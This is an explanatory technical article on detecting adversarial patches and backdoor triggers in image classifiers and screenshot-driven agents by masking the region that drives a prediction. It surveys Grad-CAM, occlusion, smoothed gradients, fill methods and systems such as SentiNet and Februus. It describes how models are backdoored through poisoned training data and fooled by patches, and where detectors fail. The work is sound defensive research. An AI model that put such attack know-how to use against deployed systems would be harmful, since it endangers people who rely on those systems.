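# Detecting attacked inputs by masking the parts that drive a model's prediction

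## How masking can reveal an attacked input

Masking-based detection is a way to check whether an attacker has altered an input to a deployed machine-learning model. Masking means deleting part of an input or replacing it with uninformative or reconstructed content, for instance by cutting a sentence from a prompt or putting a grey square over part of a photograph. Some attacks work through a small part of the input, such as a sticker on a road sign, a trigger word in a prompt or an instruction planted in a web page. Hiding that part should stop the attack and change the model's output.

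An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to every label on a fixed list. The scores are usually probabilities, and the label with the highest one is the prediction. If $f(x)_k$ is the score of label $k$ for the picture $x$, then

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \arg\max_k f(x)_k .$$

The classifier returns one label even when the picture shows several things, so whichever object pushes its own score highest wins.

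### Adversarial patches and backdoor triggers

An adversarial patch is a small image region that causes a wrong prediction in a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker can change the pixels inside the region without limit and cannot touch the rest. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a standard classifier called VGG16 gave the label "banana" with 97% confidence. They then laid a printed sticker on the table, and the same classifier gave "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker they searched for the patch $\hat p$ that best produces a chosen label $\hat y$ on average:

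$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the picture $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted at location $l$, after a rotation or rescaling $t$. The average runs over many pictures, locations and transformations, so the patch also works on scenes the attacker has never seen. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, did much worse. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier with only one correct label per picture learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and that an optimised patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

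Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a layout that resembled graffiti. Their normally trained road-sign classifier then gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. To place the stickers, they first computed a disturbance over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and looked at where the changes were concentrated.

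Production cars are harder to attack than research classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks, designed to hide a sign from the car, on four commercial car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had any effect, although an attack that did work could work every time. One likely reason is that once the cars detect a sign, they store it until they have driven past, so a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach.

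A backdoor trigger is also part of the input, but it is a pattern that works because the attacker has already trained the model to produce a chosen output when it appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. To simulate a dishonest trainer, they added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training data, each with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". The resulting network scored 89.3% on clean pictures, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a user who tested its accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. When the yellow square was present, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

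A patch exploits weaknesses that the model already has, so the attacker must compute it, and the result tends to look strange. A trigger can look like anything (Gu and colleagues also used pictures of a bomb and a flower), but it requires more access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. In both attacks, a small part of the picture determines the label and the rest hardly matters. A defender can check for this symptom without knowing which attack was used or the model's history.

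### The three-step check

The basic check has three steps.

1. Locate the region that most influences the prediction. One tool for this is a saliency map, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributes to a given prediction.
2. Mask that region. The result is a masked copy of the input, which some papers call a mutant.
3. Run the model on the masked copy and compare the new prediction with the old one.

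A hypothetical classifier with three labels might produce the following scores for a photograph of a stop sign with a small sticker near its lower edge and sky behind it.

| Picture given to the classifier | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the sticker | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | speed limit |
| Same, with the sticker covered | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | stop |
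| Same, with a patch of sky covered | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | speed limit |

Covering the sticker restores the right label, while covering an equally large piece of sky leaves the wrong label, "speed limit", unchanged. The wrong label therefore depended on the sticker.

A line of algebra shows why covering works. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write a patched picture as

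$$x' = (1-p)\odot x + p\odot\delta ,$$

where $p$ is 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the patch's content, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Let the defender's mask $m$ be 0 where it covers the picture and 1 elsewhere. If the mask covers the whole patch, then $m\odot p = 0$, and so

$$m\odot x' = m\odot x .$$

Because the mask removes the whole patch, the masked copy of the attacked picture is identical to the masked copy of the clean one. The model's output then depends only on whether it can still recognise the clean picture with a piece missing, and often it cannot.

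### Why a changed prediction does not prove an attack

If a defender raised an alarm whenever covering the most influential region changed the prediction, they would catch the sign with the sticker but also flag most ordinary photographs of stop signs. The most influential region in a clean photograph is the stop sign itself, so covering it leaves the classifier nothing to label "stop".

A mask can change the prediction on a clean picture without hiding the whole object. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a normally trained network on clean pictures of German road signs, with a single square mask covering about 8% of each picture in 36 different positions. The network got about 3% of the signs wrong when the mask was near the border, but between 50% and 59% wrong in each of four positions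 over the centre. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the mask hides the digits. An alarm triggered by any change in the prediction would therefore have gone off for about half of these clean pictures when the mask was in the middle.

Adding a confidence check would not repair the rule, because a confident new label shows that the picture contained something else to recognise, which is true of many clean pictures. In the picture of the table with the banana and the notebook, before anyone added a sticker, a sound classifier could properly switch to "notebook" with high confidence once the banana was covered. The check might help in the invented sign example, where the classifier became sure of "stop" after the sticker was gone, since a clean sign with its middle covered might leave it unsure.

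An unchanged prediction does not prove that an input is clean either. The equation above holds only if the mask covers the whole patch. If the mask misses part of it, the remainder may be enough to keep the wrong label. The same can happen when an attack uses several stickers, like the one on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign, and the defender covers only one of them. There is also a limit to how much of the picture the defender can cover. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a check that divides a picture into 256 squares and hides them one after another in random order, while tracking the model's internal summary of the picture. It uses only the first three quarters of this sequence, because beyond that point the summaries of clean pictures also shift sharply.

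Defenders therefore look for evidence beyond the change in prediction. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), an early system of this kind, used a transplant test, which pastes the suspect region onto clean pictures and checks whether it forces the same label. A sticker made to work anywhere should force it, but the word "stop" cut from a real sign mostly should not. Defenders can also try masks all over the picture and check whether the predictions agree.

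### What the check assumes about the attack

These variants rest on up to three assumptions.

Masking can reveal an attack only if the attack is confined to a region small enough that the rest of the input remains recognisable. A sticker meets this condition, but a blended trigger, which is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, does not, because a mask that removed it would remove the picture too. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of trigger inside vision transformers, image models in which many parallel components called attention heads each weigh the parts of a picture. A local trigger drew the attention of nearly all the heads. A blended trigger affected them unevenly, with some heads spreading their attention over almost the whole pattern and others focusing on a few spots.

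The region must also dominate the prediction, so that removing it removes the attacker's label. The behaviour of the attention heads under a local trigger supports this, as does Brown and colleagues' account of their patch. However, the region may not always stand out most on a saliency map. Sharma and colleagues report that LaVAN, a later attack with smaller patches, contradicted the claim that the patch becomes the most salient feature of the picture. An attack can evidently change the label without being the most salient feature, so a defender who uses a saliency map to choose what to mask may miss it.

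Some checks need the region to work on other inputs as well. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch to do this, and a fixed trigger such as the yellow square also does it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer triggers that an attacker generates separately for each picture, which do not work on other inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also relies on triggers working across inputs, but instead of masking part of an input, it blends whole other images into it and flags the input if the prediction stays suspiciously stable.

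| Step | Confined to a region | Dominates the prediction | Works on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the region with a saliency map | needed | needed | not needed |
| Masking the region and predicting again | needed | needed | not needed |
| Transplant test | needed | needed | needed |
| Trying a covering mask set | needed, up to a stated size | not needed | not needed |
| Deleting words from a prompt or passages from an agent's context | needed | needed | not needed |

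A covering mask set is a set of masks such that any patch up to a stated size is completely hidden by at least one of them. The defender does not have to find the patch, so the method can work even if the patch does not show up on a map. This makes proofs possible, and according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), almost all effective methods that prove they will detect a patch use masking. The weakness is that the defender must know the patch size in advance, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) considers this a practical limit of PatchCleanser, a widely used defence of this type.

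### Access and measures

A defender's options also depend on access to the model. A defender with white-box access can inspect the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access is enough to cover regions one by one and compare the labels. Computing a saliency map from gradients, which measure how a score responds to small changes inside the network, requires white-box access.

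The same terms describe attackers, and an attacker and a defender need not fall in the same category. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. This category includes adaptive attackers, who also know the defence and design the attack to get past it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without white-box access can build a patch on similar models and hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth, and Wang and colleagues attacked the commercial cars in the same way.

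Researchers measure the attack and the check separately. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that still produce the attacker's intended result. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave out images already in the attacker's target class. Otherwise, a genuine speed-limit sign that the model labels correctly could count as a success for the attacker. They also report accuracy on clean inputs, since poor performance in ordinary use would soon reveal the tampering.

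The check's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Gao and colleagues use terms from access control instead. They call the false positive rate the "false rejection rate" and the share of attacked inputs that get through the "false acceptance rate". The true and false positive rates both change with the defender's alarm threshold, so papers often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues tested TeCo, a detector that looks for inconsistent labels as it degrades a picture, and measured an AUC of 0.51 against one backdoor attack. TeCo flagged 55% of the attacked pictures and almost 52% of the clean ones, so it was useless against that attack.

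When attacks are rare, even a detector with a high true positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. In the same comparison, PatchProc, a detector that alters a picture patch by patch and checks whether the label changes, flagged 90.6% of the pictures carrying one trigger and 18.4% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues had put the trigger into 5% of the test pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures, the detector would catch about 45 of the 50 attacked ones and also flag about 175 of the 950 clean ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. On a road where far fewer than 5% of signs carry a hostile sticker, nearly all the alarms would be false.

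## Finding the part of an image that drives the prediction

A defender has to find the most influential part of an image before masking it. One way is to use the network's gradients to calculate which parts the prediction's score depends on. This needs white-box access but can take as little as one forward and one backward pass. The other way is to cover parts of the image in turn and record how far the score falls, which needs only black-box access but takes many more queries.

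### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gradient method that SentiNet uses. The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because the filters there respond to parts of objects and the feature maps still show roughly where those parts are.

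Let $y^c$ be the score of label $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities. For each feature map $A^k$, Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell and averages it over the map's $Z$ cells. The average is the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that a stronger response in the map would raise the label's score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

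$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Take the stop sign with a sticker again, and imagine a network with only two feature maps of 2×2 cells. The first map responds mainly to the sticker at the bottom right, and the second mainly to the sign's lettering at the top:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

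Suppose the gradients of the "speed limit" score are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the four cells of the first map, and −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 in the second. The weights are then 0.5 and −0.25, and the heatmap is

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The heatmap peaks where the sticker is. The lettering at the top left counts against "speed limit", so its total is negative and is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these tend to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this step by drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counting an error whenever the label or the box was wrong. The error rate rose from 60% to 75% when they kept the negative values.

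Even with this step, Grad-CAM shows an object's outline only roughly. In the main test, the network mislabelled 30.4% of the pictures, and either the label or the box was wrong in 56.5%. The box was therefore wrong in more than a third of the correctly labelled pictures, probably because the heatmap often covers only the part that best identifies an object, such as a person's face but not their clothes. This imprecision matters less to a defender, who is looking for whatever drives the label.

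The coarse grid is a bigger problem. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14×14 cells, so each cell represents a 16×16-pixel block of a 224×224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this is why their heatmaps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Using earlier layers doesn't easily solve the problem, because their filters respond only to local detail and their heatmaps locate objects less well.

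### From heatmap to mask

To turn the heatmap into a mask, SentiNet keeps the cells whose value is at least 15% of the maximum, the same threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw their boxes. In the example the threshold is 0.6, so the mask covers both cells in the bottom row, which include the sticker but also a piece of the sign.

Real heatmaps have the same fault. Chou and colleagues show one from a tampered face recogniser that covers both the trigger and the person's face. SentiNet separates them by working out which other labels fit parts of the picture:

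1. An algorithm called selective search divides the picture into segments, using the patterns and edges in it.
2. The classifier labels each segment on its own. SentiNet keeps the two most confident labels that differ from the original prediction. Chou and colleagues chose two because ImageNet pictures contain about 1.5 classes on average, and they recommend going slightly above that number.
3. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the whole picture for each of these labels. SentiNet cuts each heatmap at 15% and subtracts the resulting mask from the original one.

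In the example, a segment containing the lettering would get the label "stop". If the two feature maps have weights of −0.25 and 0.5 for "stop", the same arithmetic gives

$$L^{\text{stop}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the mask for "stop" covers every cell except the bottom right. Subtracting it from the "speed limit" mask leaves only the bottom right cell, which holds the sticker.

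Subtraction can also remove part of the attack, because if a patch lies on top of the true object, the heatmaps for both labels may include cells that contain the patch. SentiNet therefore also keeps the original mask, which gives it up to three candidate regions to test. Guo and colleagues point out that the trigger must also be small and have edges that a segmentation algorithm can recognise.

One advantage of a heatmap is that it can mark several regions at once. When Chou and colleagues placed two patches in each picture, SentiNet produced separate masks covering substantial parts of both in 97.4% of cases.

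### Measuring influence by occlusion

A gradient predicts what would happen if the input changed slightly. Occlusion measures what does happen when a region disappears. If $f(x)_k$ is the score of the predicted label and $x_{-r}$ is the picture with region $r$ covered, the region's influence is

$$I(r) = f(x)_k - f(x_{-r})_k .$$

In the earlier table of stop-sign scores, the sticker has an influence of 0.88 on "speed limit" and the patch of sky only 0.01.

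Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the top label to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the score most. A region can therefore produce a strong response inside the network without determining the label.

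Occlusion does not need gradients, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes, but it works best when the model returns scores. If the model returns only a label, the defender learns nothing about a region unless covering it changes that label.

The number of queries depends on the size of the square and how far it moves each time. For a square of width $w$ that moves $s$ pixels at a time across a picture of width $N$, it is

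$$\left(\frac{N-w}{s}+1\right)^2 .$$

Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares between 10 and 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps. Moving a 35-pixel square across a 224-pixel picture takes 784 queries in 7-pixel steps and 36,100 in one-pixel steps. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM produces very similar maps with a tiny fraction of the computation. The size of the square also limits what occlusion can find. A patch that fills 5% of the picture is about 50 pixels wide, so a 35-pixel square can hide only about half of it. A much larger square would hide the whole patch but might also hide the true object.

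Covering whole segments takes fewer queries and adapts to the shapes in the image. TRIM, a detector from *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), covers one segment at a time and needs only the model's predicted labels. It discards the largest segments, which leaves about 4 per image in CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and about 52 per image in a subset of ImageNet.

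Attacks with several triggers remain a problem when the defender covers one region at a time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that TRIM can miss a weaker trigger if a dominant one keeps the predicted label from changing. Two equally strong triggers could hide each other in the same way.

### Smoothed gradients

Gradients can give finer detail than Grad-CAM if the defender calculates them for individual pixels:

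$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of label $c$, and the resulting saliency map has the same resolution as the picture. Such maps are usually speckled with high values in places that seem random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, argued that the gradient fluctuates sharply over very small distances. They altered a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the gradients at a single pixel changed significantly although the classifier's label stayed correct. Their remedy was to average the maps of $n$ copies of the picture, each with different random noise:

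$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c\left(x+\varepsilon_i\right), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, with about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20%.

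Smoothing removes speckle but does not correct other errors in the map. According to *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), a smoothed map inherits the underlying method's sensitivity to transformations of the input. Smilkov and colleagues also describe saturation, in which a feature strongly affects the score but a small change to it has almost no effect. The feature's gradient is then low, even though covering it completely would reveal its importance.

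Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, because nobody knows which pixels a map of an ordinary photograph should highlight. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) used smoothed gradients to find patches in *Jujutsu*, and could measure how much each step helped because they knew where the patches were. Jujutsu replaces each value in the map with the average of the 51×51 values around it, then draws a square box at the highest point, covering about 20% of the picture. Averaging helps because a patch has a dense cluster of influential pixels, while natural features in the same picture may produce only a few isolated peaks. On ImageNet pictures with patches covering 10% of the area, averaging raised the share of attacks detected from 91.9% to 98.4%.

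### How localisation errors affect detection

SentiNet caught 99.2% of attacks on a face recogniser but only 85.0% on a road-sign detector. Chou and colleagues think the likely cause is a coarser heatmap. Grad-CAM used a 12×12 layer in the road-sign detector and a 16×16 layer in the face recogniser, so each cell in the detector took up nearly 1.8 times as large a share of the heatmap's area. Larger cells are more likely to mix the trigger with its surroundings, and the mask then includes irrelevant features that make the later tests less precise. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the resolution alone. The triggers' positions could also have contributed, since the road-sign trigger was a yellow flower just below the word "stop", while the face recogniser's trigger was in the bottom right corner of the picture.

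Small patches make localisation harder too. SentiNet detected 98.5% of attacks in its original ImageNet test, where the patches filled about a quarter of the image. When Chen and colleagues tested it with patches filling 5% to 7% of the image, it detected only 73.0%, and they criticise it for not locating patches reliably. But they also used a different network, so patch size may not explain the whole drop.

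A defender can compensate for imprecise localisation by covering a larger area, but this causes more false alarms. Enlarging Jujutsu's box from 12% to 30% of the picture raised its detection rate from 91.9% to 99.1% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 7.8%. The box also has to suit the shape of the patch. For long, narrow patches, Chen and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the shape and switched to a rectangular box.

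*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. The detector combines the two approaches to finding a region. It uses gradients to help propose and rank candidate regions, then blurs each of the top four and measures how much the agent's internal state changes. Kou and colleagues chose this design because testing every region would be too slow while the agent is working.

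The table shows how well the chosen region matched the trigger when the detector correctly raised an alarm. Overlap is the area shared by the region and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Trigger and its effect | Centre of region inside trigger | Overlap above one half |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a fixed corner, causes a fixed click | 86.2% | 67.3% |
| Banner, causes a click on the banner | 99.3% | 0.0% |
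| Icon in a random place, causes a click on the icon | 91.0% | 13.8% |
| Icon in a fixed corner, causes the agent to type a text | 49.4% | 32.3% |

The detector still caught 99.9% of the attacks in the last row because it also checks whether changing the user's instruction changes the agent's internal state, which does not depend on finding the trigger. A defence that relies on masking alone lacks this second check. Masking a region centred on the trigger may still leave enough of it visible for the attack to succeed, so Kou and colleagues use the region to show a human operator where to look.

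### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether the defender has access to the model's gradients, and then on the size of the smallest patch they expect, the number of suspect regions and the number of queries they can make.

| Method | Gradients | Work per picture | Finest detail | Several suspect regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | needed | one forward and a partial backward pass for one label | one cell of the feature map | can mark them together |
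| Smoothed gradients | needed | about 50 forward and backward passes | one pixel before averaging | a single box finds one per round |
| Sliding square | not needed | hundreds to tens of thousands of queries | width of the square | may miss regions that keep the same label |
| Segment by segment | not needed | about 4 to 52 queries in TRIM's tests | one segment | may miss regions that keep the same label |
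| Gradients, then masking | needed | a gradient map and a few masked copies | one candidate region | tests each candidate separately |

If the defender can only query the model, covering segments usually takes fewer queries than sliding a square across the image. The sliding square is worth the extra queries if a patch might blend into its surroundings, because a segmentation algorithm could then put both in the same segment.

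A defender with access to gradients can use Grad-CAM, which takes the least computation, as long as the patch spans several cells of its grid. A patch filling 5% of a 224-pixel picture is about three cells wide on a 14×14 grid. For smaller patches or coarser grids, smoothed gradients give finer detail. A defender who can run more queries can then cover the few highest-ranked regions and measure their influence directly.

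If an image may contain several patches, the defender can use Grad-CAM to mark them all at once or repeat a single-box search, removing each patch it finds. Chen and colleagues extended Jujutsu with the repeated search, and it detected 96.2% of attacks with two patches and 96.8% with three.

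## Covering the region and checking the prediction again

A defender who covers a region has to fill it with something, because a convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels. The simplest fills are a flat colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region. Other fills reconstruct what the picture might have shown there. The choice matters because the defender treats a changed label as evidence about the region, and a fill can change the label by itself.

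### How a crude fill changes the prediction

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph and gave it to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The label changed whether they covered the most salient, least salient or random parts. The new labels were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. When they blacked out a random half of many ImageNet pictures, the predictions were concentrated on a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even when they blacked out only a quarter of the picture, most of the new labels had little to do with what remained visible.

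This effect, called missingness bias, can make a clean picture look attacked. It might also hide a real attack if the fill happens to push the model towards the attacker's label. For example, if a patch makes the model predict "crossword puzzle", covering it with black squares might leave that prediction unchanged.

The colour and outline of a mask can both affect the new prediction. According to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), black fill often led networks to label a prairie grouse a "black grouse", while networks trained on images with grey squares handled grey fill well. Some objects, such as sunglasses, were still recognisable from the shape of the mask covering them, so a mask that follows a region's outline exactly can preserve some of the evidence it was meant to remove.

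Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same problem in a vision transformer that labels brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed the label from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often each label occurs with and without masking. If the model gives label $k$ to a share $p_k$ of clean pictures and a share $q_k$ of randomly masked ones, the bias is

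$$D = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Suppose a model labels 50% of clean scans "healthy" and 80% of the same scans after masking. Then $D = 0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$, whereas a fill that left the shares unchanged would score 0. A defender can use $D$ to compare fills on clean pictures before deployment. But $D$ doesn't reflect label changes that cancel out, so the defender should also count how many labels change.

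Retraining the model or deleting the covered region from its input can reduce the bias without a better fill. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of their squares blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable. A vision transformer does not need this retraining, because it treats a picture as a set of squares, called tokens, and can run without some of them. When they deleted tokens instead of blackening pixels, the transformer usually kept its label or moved to a related one. However, deleting tokens requires control over how the model runs.

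A defender who can see only the model's scores could use MCal, a correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose. It replaces the vector of scores $z$ with $Wz+b$. The defender trains the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ on pairs of clean and masked pictures, so that each masked copy receives the label of its clean original. The bias from masking depends on how much of the picture is missing, so they recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction. They tested MCal on medical models and on explanations of those models' predictions, so it is unclear how well it would work on attacked inputs.

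### Reconstructing the missing part

A flat colour can be good enough if the mask is small and accurate. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, trained a second network to mark the pixels of a patch and replaced them with the average colour of the dataset. They also tested this fill with a perfect mask. On ImageNet, patches covering 2% of the picture cut accuracy from 81.6% to 14.4%, and filling them using the perfect mask restored it to 81.4%. On satellite pictures with patches covering 9%, accuracy recovered only to 87.8%, compared with 92.9% on clean pictures. Some patches cover the main object, and a flat colour cannot restore what they hide.

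Telea's algorithm, a classical method for repairing photographs, fills the gap from its surroundings. Each missing pixel $p$ becomes a weighted average of the known pixels $q$ within a radius $r$:

$$\hat x(p) = \frac{\sum_{q\in N_r(p)} w(p,q)\,x(q)}{\sum_{q\in N_r(p)} w(p,q)}$$

This is fast and produces a smooth fill, but it cannot rebuild an object. Three kinds of generative model can:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that fills the gap and a discriminator that learns to tell filled pictures from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the fills more realistic.
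- A masked autoencoder learns to predict the hidden squares of a picture from the visible ones.
- A diffusion model turns random noise into picture content in many small steps, using the visible surroundings as a guide.

Generative fills should cause fewer false alarms on clean pictures. If the defender covers one wheel of a car, the generative model can use the rest of the car to fill in a wheel, and the label should stay the same. A trigger is unrelated to the scene, so nothing in the rest of the picture would lead the model to recreate it. But Sridhar and colleagues note that generative models can also add artefacts.

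Filling the masked region can still bring the trigger back if some of it remains visible. Suppose Telea's algorithm fills a pixel from two clean neighbours of brightness 100, each with weight 0.4, and a leftover trigger pixel of brightness 250 with weight 0.2. The result is 130 instead of 100 because some of the trigger's brightness has spread into the gap. Xu and colleagues found that leftover pixels at the edge of a patch could defeat their defence, so they enlarged each mask by a few pixels to reduce the problem.

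A fill made from the region itself has a similar weakness. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) blurred entire pictures of faces, and one trigger still worked 99.9% of the time. They also tested DiffPure, which adds a little noise to the whole picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded about 16% of the time. On faces, DiffPure changed expressions and features that the recogniser needed.

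*DisPatch* (2025) also regenerates the whole picture, but it hides each part before replacing it. It uses two complementary grids of squares, so a diffusion model replaces everything in two passes without needing to locate the patch. But each pass relies on the squares that remain visible, so a patch larger than one square could still influence its own replacement.

| Fill | What it needs | Main weakness |
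|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or average colour | nothing beyond the mask | can suggest a label by its colour or shape |
| Blurred copy | nothing beyond the mask | can preserve the trigger |
| Telea's algorithm | clean pixels around the gap | cannot rebuild objects |
| GAN | training on similar pictures | gets worse as the gap grows |
| Masked autoencoder | a pretrained model | loses detail that the classifier may need |
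| Diffusion model | a pretrained model and much more computation | can invent content |

### Repairing the picture before classifying it

A good reconstruction can reveal an attack and may also let the classifier recover the right label from the repaired picture. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) describes an early system for this. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label, replaces everything above a threshold with a grey box, fills the box with a GAN and classifies the result. Removing the region without filling it in had lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

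Doan and colleagues trained the GAN on unlabelled pictures with grey masks of random sizes in random places. Two discriminators, one scoring the whole picture and the other only the filled area, made the fill consistent with the scene and sharp in detail. They set the heatmap threshold once for each task, removing as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean pictures below 2%.

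Before the defence, the triggers worked every time. The table shows the results afterwards.

| Task | Attack success with Februus | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with Februus | Accuracy on attacked pictures with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German road signs | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian road signs | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
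| Faces | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

On road signs, Februus did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, probably because the region it removes from a clean picture is part of the sign.

The repair also works less well when the trigger is large. Doan and colleagues enlarged the trigger on German road signs, and accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the picture. At 25%, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but the classifier labelled just 80.61% of the repaired pictures correctly, because the GAN could not rebuild enough of the sign after the trigger was removed.

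Februus also depends heavily on the heatmap. When Sun and colleagues applied it to a face recogniser based on ResNet-50, using a newer variant of Grad-CAM, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 65.5%, even with the best of the three thresholds they tried. The good results on clean pictures in the table may therefore not carry over to other networks.

Sun and colleagues' own system avoids heatmaps and needs only the labels that the model returns. It uses a masked autoencoder both to find the trigger and to repair the picture:

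1. It divides the picture into a 14×14 grid, hides a random 75% of the squares and reconstructs them. It does this 25 times with different masks.
2. It gives each square two scores. One is high where the reconstructions differ from the original picture. The other is high if the label tended to change when that square was hidden.
3. It hides groups of neighbouring squares with high scores. If the label changes, it raises the scores of those squares, and otherwise it lowers them.
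4. It averages the two scores, reconstructs the squares above a set of thresholds and classifies the repaired picture. The thresholds rise if necessary to keep the repair within a quarter of the picture.

The two scores suit triggers of different sizes. A random mask hides a trigger inside one square 75% of the time, but it hides all of a trigger spread over four squares only 31% of the time, and all of one spread over nine squares only 7% of the time. The score based on labels therefore works best for small triggers, while a larger trigger shows up more clearly as a difference between the picture and its reconstruction.

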